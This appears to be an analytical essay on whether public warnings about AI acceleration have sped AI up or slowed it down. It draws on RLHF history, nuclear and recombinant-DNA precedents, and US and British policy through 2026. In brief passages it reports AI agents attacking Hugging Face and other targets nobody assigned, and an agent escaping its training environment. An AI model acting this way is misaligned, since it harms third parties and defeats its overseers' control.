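WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet, had a different justification. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led work on it at OpenAI, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. That argument attracted several researchers motivated by alignment. ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI, inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher who was on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

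Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind. Senior scientists there thought an AI needed experience of a real or simulated world, and they paid relatively little attention to language models. Irving told them they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected the method to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

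Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the researchers built this assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

Anthropic may also have gained a competitive advantage from taking acceleration warnings seriously. One LessWrong user argued that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI do not take recursive self-improvement or superintelligence seriously, while people at Anthropic tend to, and that this helped Anthropic catch up from very far behind. This is hard to test because Anthropic also started with people who had built GPT-3.

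Some researchers went further and argued, as defenders of the founders did, that a later start could mean a sharper jump in capability. They called the stock of unused advances an "overhang", and Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would add to it because people would underestimate AI for longer. Ngo replies that safety researchers have found reasons to speed up almost every input to AI, which leaves little to slow progress afterwards. The strongest remaining candidate for slowing it was the supply of chips. But many of the same people now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. In that case, the shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion, and the earlier acceleration would have brought it closer.

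### How much did RLHF matter?

Christiano has defended his work partly by denying that RLHF was very important to ChatGPT. He thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning to train the model to imitate examples of good conversations. On this view, the safety researchers gave OpenAI a somewhat better method for a product it could have released anyway.

Ngo's best evidence against this is OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo takes the larger model to have already had supervised training. If it had not, the result would show only that some further training helps, which Christiano accepts. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, also pointed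 out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its raters, so their preferences probably exaggerate the improvement. Ngo's other example is the early Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and produced unhinged answers. This is suggestive, but Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

Both men could be partly right. OpenAI could probably have released a worse chatbot without RLHF, and that chatbot might still have attracted a lot of investment, though perhaps more slowly.

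Ngo's stronger reply to the general claim that somebody else would have done the work is that, at the leading laboratories, the somebody else was often another researcher worried about alignment. Suppose three teams each plan to release a chatbot, and each would go ahead within months if the other two held back. Each team can truthfully say that its own decision makes little difference, but if cautious people lead all three, they could delay chatbots considerably by waiting together.

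How long that delay would have lasted depends on what everyone outside the group would have done. Hao believes only OpenAI could have produced large language models. Ngo disagrees, arguing that Hao gives too little weight to the steady improvement in computer chips, which would have made such models cheaper for others to build.

### How far the history can be trusted

Ngo knew many of the people involved, so he could report arguments that outsiders never heard. But he relies heavily on memory and private conversations, and he has withdrawn one claim, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how AI improves with scale. He is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

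Schulman's career is also weaker evidence about the effect of warnings than it first appears. He co-wrote an early paper on AI safety, but he worked mainly on reinforcement learning and might well have built chatbots without reading about the danger. To count ChatGPT against the warnings, a critic would have to show that they drew people like him into AI development, which is as hard as showing that a book led someone to become a safety researcher.

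Safety researchers who were drawn in by warnings and then held back from advancing AI barely appear in a history of famous AI systems. In early 2023, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed how language models could become more capable if they were given space to write out their reasoning. They thought this was an obvious way to advance AI, so they published nothing about it and went on with other research. Jan Kulveit, a member of the group, says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and finding funding. MIRI likewise announced in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default.

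Kulveit's experience means that recruits probably accelerated AI less often than Ngo's examples suggest. It also supports Ngo's explanation of why some did. Researchers gain money, status and colleagues by making AI more capable, and may struggle to stay in the field if they keep quiet.

### Where recruits work, and on what

Warnings have turned some cautious readers into researchers and donors, but recruits can increase the danger as well as reduce it. About 85 of the 620 technical safety staff in the 2025 count, or one in seven, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. MATS, a large training programme, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but that figure includes people at AI companies.

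Where someone works is only a rough guide to what they contribute. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI, accepts in a reply to Ngo that alignment research has accelerated AI by making it more valuable commercially, and he calls the arguments about overhangs bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thinks Ngo assumes the benefits were close to zero. Marks argues that today's AI systems could do much more damage than they do but mostly refrain, that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people monitor it, and that they can help with safety research. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but puts most of this down to luck.

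Useful safety work may change little if companies would have done it anyway. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or deleting their files. One commenter on Ngo's history argued that researchers should therefore concentrate on problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. Another replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it is obvious enough for the world to pause until it is solved. Early research on visible problems could still help during that period.

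In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter claimed that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake. If that is right, warnings largely recruit people to spread further warnings. These recruits would do good only if the further warnings did, so their work could not settle whether warnings help.

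Marks thinks it very unlikely that someone trying to improve the world should work on accelerating a favourite AI developer. He recommends working at independent research and testing organisations, at government institutes or on the companies' own safety teams. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Explaining his move to government, he wrote that technical safety work in the laboratories both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but he had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

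## Do governments respond by regulating or by racing?

Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond to warnings about AI by speeding it up, not by restraining it as many of the people giving the warnings hope. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will drive research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every important new technology for a hundred years. Regulation would then only move the work from private companies to the government, most likely the military, which would probably employ the same researchers.

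Karnofsky has a milder version of this fear. On Cold Takes, he describes government culture as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten everyone at once, such as pandemics. Security officials who hear that AI is dangerous may therefore conclude that "we've gotta build it first". A government could act on that conclusion by helping its own companies go faster, without running any laboratories itself, so Karnofsky could be right even if Landau-Taylor is wrong.

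Defenders of the warnings reply that regulators cannot act on a danger nobody has described to them. An official who has never heard of recursive self-improvement will not ask a company whether the process has started. Officials can also learn from accidents, but if an AI system escaped human control, the first serious accident might come too late for them to use what they learned.

### Warnings about the atomic bomb

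In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep key results secret before he tried warning anyone. He asked other physicists not to publish findings on whether fission releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The plan needed everyone's cooperation, as a pause in AI would, and it ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined and, in April, published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about chain reactions. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the army that fission might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in existence, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage.

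Szilard then tried to warn the American government, drafting most of a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help speed up the experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. The work moved slowly for the next two years, but the government eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

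A British warning had more effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. (The true figure was tens of kilograms, but many physicists had assumed tons.) They warned that the radiation would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. But they saw no defence except the threat of retaliating with the same weapon, so they recommended starting production as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with it. The government formed an expert committee, known as MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its findings helped persuade Roosevelt to approve a much larger effort that October.

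Einstein's letter drew attention to a possibility that physicists had already discussed in print, and it led to $6,000 in research funding. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum supplied a calculation that nobody had published, and Britain started a serious programme. In Bostrom's terms, the letter was closer to an attention hazard and the memorandum to an idea hazard. Acceleration warnings are more like the letter, which suggests that people who cite the Manhattan Project overestimate what a warning can do by itself. However, officials today do not need a physicist's calculation to convince them that AI works, because AI products are already on sale.

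Germany's record also supports the point that a government that wants to be first still has to believe it can succeed. Harteck and Groth argued bluntly for racing, and the army started a programme. But by 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small.

Szilard, Frisch and Peierls feared the atomic bomb but recommended work on it anyway, because they expected a rival to build it. The comparison with AI holds in this respect, since Altman reasoned the same way when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to get ahead of Google. Governments might find this reasoning even more natural than companies do, because defending against rivals is part of a government's job.

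An atomic bomb mainly endangers its targets, while acceleration warnings describe a technology that could escape its builders' control. The physicists working on the bomb faced a similar danger in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and the work continued. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for an AI system that improves itself, so a government that took the danger seriously would have better reason to hesitate than the physicists had.

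The countries that built the atomic bomb were also at war or expected to be, and almost no private investor would have paid for one, so government money created the industry. With AI, private companies were spending billions before most governments took notice, so a government that decides to race adds less to total spending than Roosevelt did.

Governments that raced to build nuclear weapons later worked together to restrain others, and to some extent themselves. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. This history is encouraging only if the world can survive an AI race long enough for governments to cooperate.

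### What a gap in the journals revealed

By 1940 most American and British physicists had accepted Szilard's case for secrecy. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a fission discovery he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too. Stalin's government authorised a programme in September.

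Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet spies had passed on the MAUD committee's findings in 1941, so the Soviet government already had better evidence than a gap in the journals. Still, Flerov's inference was correct, which is a good reason to doubt that silence would have kept a major technology hidden.

Secrecy was better at protecting details. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme, but the Germans clearly knew a reactor was possible and lacked a result that would have helped them build one.

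Flerov's letter is weaker evidence against the asymmetric-audience argument than it first appears. He noticed that physicists had stopped publishing physics, whereas the argument is that people who warn about AI should stop while researchers keep publishing or selling what they make. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about AI, nobody would have noticed a gap, but their silence also would not have concealed anything about how to build AI.

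### The biologists who stopped

Scientists' warnings have sometimes led to restraint. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They feared that altered microbes might escape and cause disease. At the Asilomar conference, about 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed on how to resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would not go ahead. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

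So when the American government was told that a powerful new technology was dangerous, it responded with safety rules, contrary to Landau-Taylor's claim about what it has always done. President Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons is another counterexample. Advisers had argued that the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear arms, and that American work on them might show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

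Asilomar resembles the AI case in that people who understood the work raised the alarm themselves, before any disaster. But Berg and his colleagues were asking their own small profession for restraint. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, which gave the government an easy way to enforce the rules. They also lost little by waiting a few months, since the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. An AI company that stopped for a few months could lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals.

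The scientists' restraint did not bind the Soviet Union, either. Before they met at Asilomar, it had already begun a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons, despite having signed the treaty that banned them. The biologists' public caution therefore did not cause the programme, but this sort of case still worries officials when somebody proposes a pause.

Judging by these precedents, the warning itself seems to matter less than how useful officials think the technology would be and whether they expect a rival to get it. Nixon thought biological weapons were of little use. The biologists' funders were not racing anyone. Roosevelt and Churchill faced a powerful weapon and a likely German programme, so they built the atomic bomb. On both counts, AI looks more like the bomb.

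### Britain's summit

The British government's first major response to AI warnings was cautious. In an October 2023 speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a statement from that May, signed by hundreds of AI experts and executives, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not mention AI speeding up its own development, so it is not strictly an acceleration warning. But Sunak also said that humanity might lose control of a superintelligent system.

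A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also set up the AI Safety Institute to test such models.

Sunak responded to the warnings with both caution and competition. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good laws, and he promoted the country as a place to build AI. The declaration was not binding. A critic could fairly call this a weak response to a warning of extinction. But an institute that employs people to examine AI models is close to what defenders of warnings say governments need, and it is hard to see why Sunak would have created one if nobody had warned him.

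His successors moved towards competition for a while. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. That month, Britain and the United States also declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

### America's turn towards winning

Joe Biden's administration had also chosen caution. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

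This is the competition frame Karnofsky feared, but it is harder to show that warnings produced it. Trump and Vance treated talk of danger as an obstacle, not as a reason for America to have AI first. They had other reasons to want a lead, including trade, jobs and China's progress, and companies had been telling politicians about AI's potential for years.

A congressional advisory body came closer to Landau-Taylor's prediction. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Like the friend in Karnofsky's story, the commission focused on the technology's power and left out the danger. It described systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task but did not mention losing control of them. However, the proposed programme relied on contracts with private AI companies, and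 no government laboratory has since taken over the race.

The best evidence of how a senior official responded to an acceleration warning is an interview Vance gave in May 2025. He told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published the previous month in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

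Vance evidently understood the danger, and answered as he did because he was weighing it against the danger of a rival, the same reasoning Szilard and Altman used. This doesn't show that the scenario made him keener on racing. He gave his Paris speech two months before the scenario came out, and what he told Douthat was, if anything, less certain than the speech.

### Early access and export controls

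The Trump administration had prepared an executive order on advanced AI by May 2026, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he was unwilling to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

Trump's executive order creates a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that an abandoned draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners could have it, and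 that some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 days. The order includes a clause that it should not be read as mandatory licensing.

Both frames influenced the result. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration, in which officials on one side feared that advanced models would make cyberattacks much worse. Lawyers at Lewis Brisbois name the arrival of new frontier models as the catalyst. The officials seem to have been responding to what AI could already do rather than to a forecast that it would soon improve itself. Warnings may have prepared some of them to take hacking seriously, but the order's main provisions show no sign that anyone had recursive self-improvement in mind.

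On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration went much further than a voluntary system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice.

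For 19 days, the government that had promised to win the AI race held back Anthropic, one of its own leading companies. This does not fit Landau-Taylor's prediction well, since he expected officials to drive the research forward. But the government used export controls, a competitive tool meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so it could have acted to protect the public, to keep a powerful capability from rivals, or both. The administration has not published the framework it now uses to review models, which makes its motives unusually hard to judge.

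The secrecy also matters for the future. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Officials with that much discretion could delay a dangerous model, but they could just as easily let through one they wanted for themselves. The agencies involved include the National Security Agency, which protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a month with a model that is very good at hacking would help it do either.

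The change also surprised companies that had supported Trump because they expected him to leave them alone. Some in the industry soon longed for Biden's approach to regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Within three years, the United States had required companies to report on their models, abandoned the requirement in the name of dominance, and then forced a company to withdraw its best products. Acceleration warnings circulated throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain the changes of direction.

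### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave the clearest example so far of a head of government acting on an acceleration warning. He was answering questions from the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received the day before from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

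The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

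Burnham concluded that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed that the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

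The British case is very good evidence for the reply to Landau-Taylor. Extinction warnings helped lead Sunak to found the institute in 2023. Its directors wrote a warning about acceleration in 2026, and Burnham, a prime minister from a different party, quoted it and called for restraint. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and did not propose that Britain build such a system first.

The letter was only one influence, however. Burnham had already said in September that AI would top the G20 agenda. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing, and he told the committee that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was necessary. A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.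 A prime minister might well have announced something about AI that week without the letter, but would have been less likely to talk about recursive self-improvement.

Compared with the United States or China, Britain also gives up little by proposing limits, and it gains some influence by chairing the talks. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and no British-owned developer is close to winning the race. Burnham's response is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it expected to win.

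It is also only a proposal. The bill Burnham promised alongside it concerns cybersecurity, and the four principles have no legal force. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles were the start of a conversation. Meanwhile, he has told every other member of the G20 that AI may soon be able to improve itself, and some of their security officials may draw the conclusion Karnofsky fears.

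### Money for and against regulation

A politician who takes a warning seriously may also face an industry that does not want new rules. In the 2026 congressional elections, much of the industry's money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

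*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency, which leaves a similar $80 million for AI. Donations were larger. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few leading figures had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That total includes money from Anthropic, so it is not the amount spent against regulation.

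Opponents of regulation had the larger network, but they did not outspend their rivals everywhere. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). The campaign against him was meant to discourage regulators, but it may have made more people aware of the reasons for regulation.

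Leading the Future was more careful after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

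These results do not show that voters want restraint in AI development. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, which suggests that the parties' popularity mattered more than AI did. People may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills. The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

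The AI industry did not get the result it wanted from its political spending, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI now has less reason to fear Leading the Future than before the election, although $20 million is still enough to worry a candidate in a close primary.

The spending also makes it harder to weigh the warnings' harms against their benefits. Warnings that lead to bills such as the RAISE Act can provoke ambitious actors to organise against regulation, which is a harm. But Public First could match their spending in New York partly because of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety. If Anthropic's contribution to the race counts partly as a harm of the warnings, its spending in support of regulation should count partly as a benefit. Anthropic may want regulation for selfish reasons, since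 a large company can afford to comply with requirements that would burden a smaller competitor, but a law passed for those reasons could still make AI safer.

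## Do new warnings still matter when AI developers already know?

Even if decades of warnings about AI acceleration have done great net harm, the next one could still do good. The marginal effect is the difference one more warning would make. Only that effect matters to someone deciding whether to speak now, because nobody can undo the total effect of past warnings.

An invented example shows how much the effect of one more warning can differ from the combined effect of all warnings so far. Suppose each warning gets the message to half of the ambitious actors who don't yet have it, but to only 2% of the cautious readers who don't, because ambitious actors follow technology more closely. If everyone got the message, the ambitious actors would bring dangerous AI 20 months closer and the cautious readers would add 20 months of preparation. The first warning then causes 10 months of acceleration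 and 0.4 months of preparation. The sixth is the first to do more good than harm. The eleventh brings dangerous AI about seven hours closer and adds about ten days of preparation, even though the eleven warnings together have caused about 20 months of acceleration and only about 4 months of preparation.

The example assumes that ambitious actors learn first, which is clearly true of the leading developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The public is further behind, since only about a quarter of Americans mention AI unprompted as a possible cause of human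 extinction. Officials are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares rousing political institutions to two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The warnings of 2026 suggest that a warning can do more than tell people something they did not know, contrary to another assumption in the example.

### What followed the warnings of 2026

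People who act after a warning might have done the same without it. The evidence that the warning influenced them is stronger if they cite it as their reason, and weaker if they already agreed with it.

On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI systems might become able to build their own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Clark and co-author Marina Favaro reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. They wanted the world to have the option to pause, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

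Eight days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Trump had signed his executive order on AI two days before the statement, so officials were already acting, and the administration's secrecy makes it very hard to tell whether the statement influenced them at all.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he did not think Anthropic's warning was "a genuine call to slow down". The company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. Giansiracusa also saw no chance of a slowdown, because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

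On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. The first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

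Both reasons are recent events. Amodei had known the arguments for slowing down for years, about as well as any reader could, but it took new evidence to change his mind about pace. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Giansiracusa may therefore have been too sure about Musk, although responding favourably is easy.

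On 28 September a group of researchers published a paper warning that an intelligence explosion could compress a year of advances into weeks. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They said the explosion was far from certain, because limited computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it. They wanted governments to see more clearly how far companies had automated AI research, and they asked for mandatory incident reporting and ways to pause some of the work.

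OpenAI proposed limits on AI two months later, but the paper probably did not persuade it to. Pachocki had helped write the paper, and earlier in September he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The paper is better evidence of what he thought than of why. Burnham's response in November, the clearest from any government, drew on a letter from Britain's own AI Security Institute.

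The statement of 18 November was aimed only at Anthropic. Its signatories wanted to curb the company's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". They included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of duplicity for warning the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted the company to stop its work on recursive self-improvement immediately and push for laws that would make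 its competitors stop too.

Any effect on Anthropic is hard to find. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but this was not clearly a concession, because Amodei had already written in September that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) had published the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Pachocki suggested that developers use perplexity to set common limits, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

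Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

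In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own curve. His main reservation was that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make their models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

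Kaplan's disclosure has the best-documented cause of all these events, because he says he was "responding in kind", but it was only a disclosure, not a pause. The one pause that OpenAI reports, in September, came after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The developers' behaviour mostly fits the idea of saturation. But people who already know about a danger may still need to know what their rivals will do. Suppose two companies want to slow down, and each would if it were at least 80% sure that the other would too. Another essay about the danger wouldn't give either company that assurance, but a public commitment from its rival might. Amodei's essay drew public support from Altman and Musk within days, and that support may have been more useful than anything they learned about AI from the essay.

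### New listeners and new information

Even if today's AI developers may already know what a warning would tell them, new people keep gaining the means to act on it. Investors make fortunes and look for somewhere to put them, engineers leave their employers to start companies, and ministers who have never thought about AI take office. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article about recursive self-improvement (RSI), quotes the analyst Michael Spencer's observation that the latest huge seed rounds, the first large investments in new companies, had gone to start-ups focused on self-improvement. The article does not say where their backers got the idea. They could have heard it from people warning about AI, but they could just as easily have got it from looking at Anthropic's revenue.

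Anyone relying on saturation should therefore ask who could still enter the race. A new frontier laboratory needs vast computing power, so a large state could start one but most newly interested engineers could not. In the invented example, a single government that first heard the message at the eleventh warning could easily do more harm than the seven hours allowed for.

A leading developer's warning can also contain information that its rivals lack. Yudkowsky could tell people that self-improving AI was possible and dangerous, but he had no figures from inside a frontier laboratory. Anthropic published several such figures in June. In one test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled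 human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

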